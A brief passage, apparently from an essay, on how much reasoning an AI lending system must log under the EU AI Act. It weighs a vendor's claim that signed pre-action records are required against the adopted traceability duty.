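It is less clear how much such a lender would have to log about reasons. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026* argues that the logs must make it possible to reconstruct why the system permitted an action, and that only signed records written before each action are enough. AgenticRail has a commercial interest in that reading. The duty as adopted covers events and a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose, but does not require signed records or a list of justifications. A lender could plausibly log each application, decision and error for six months and still be unable to tell a rejected borrower which belief led to the decision.
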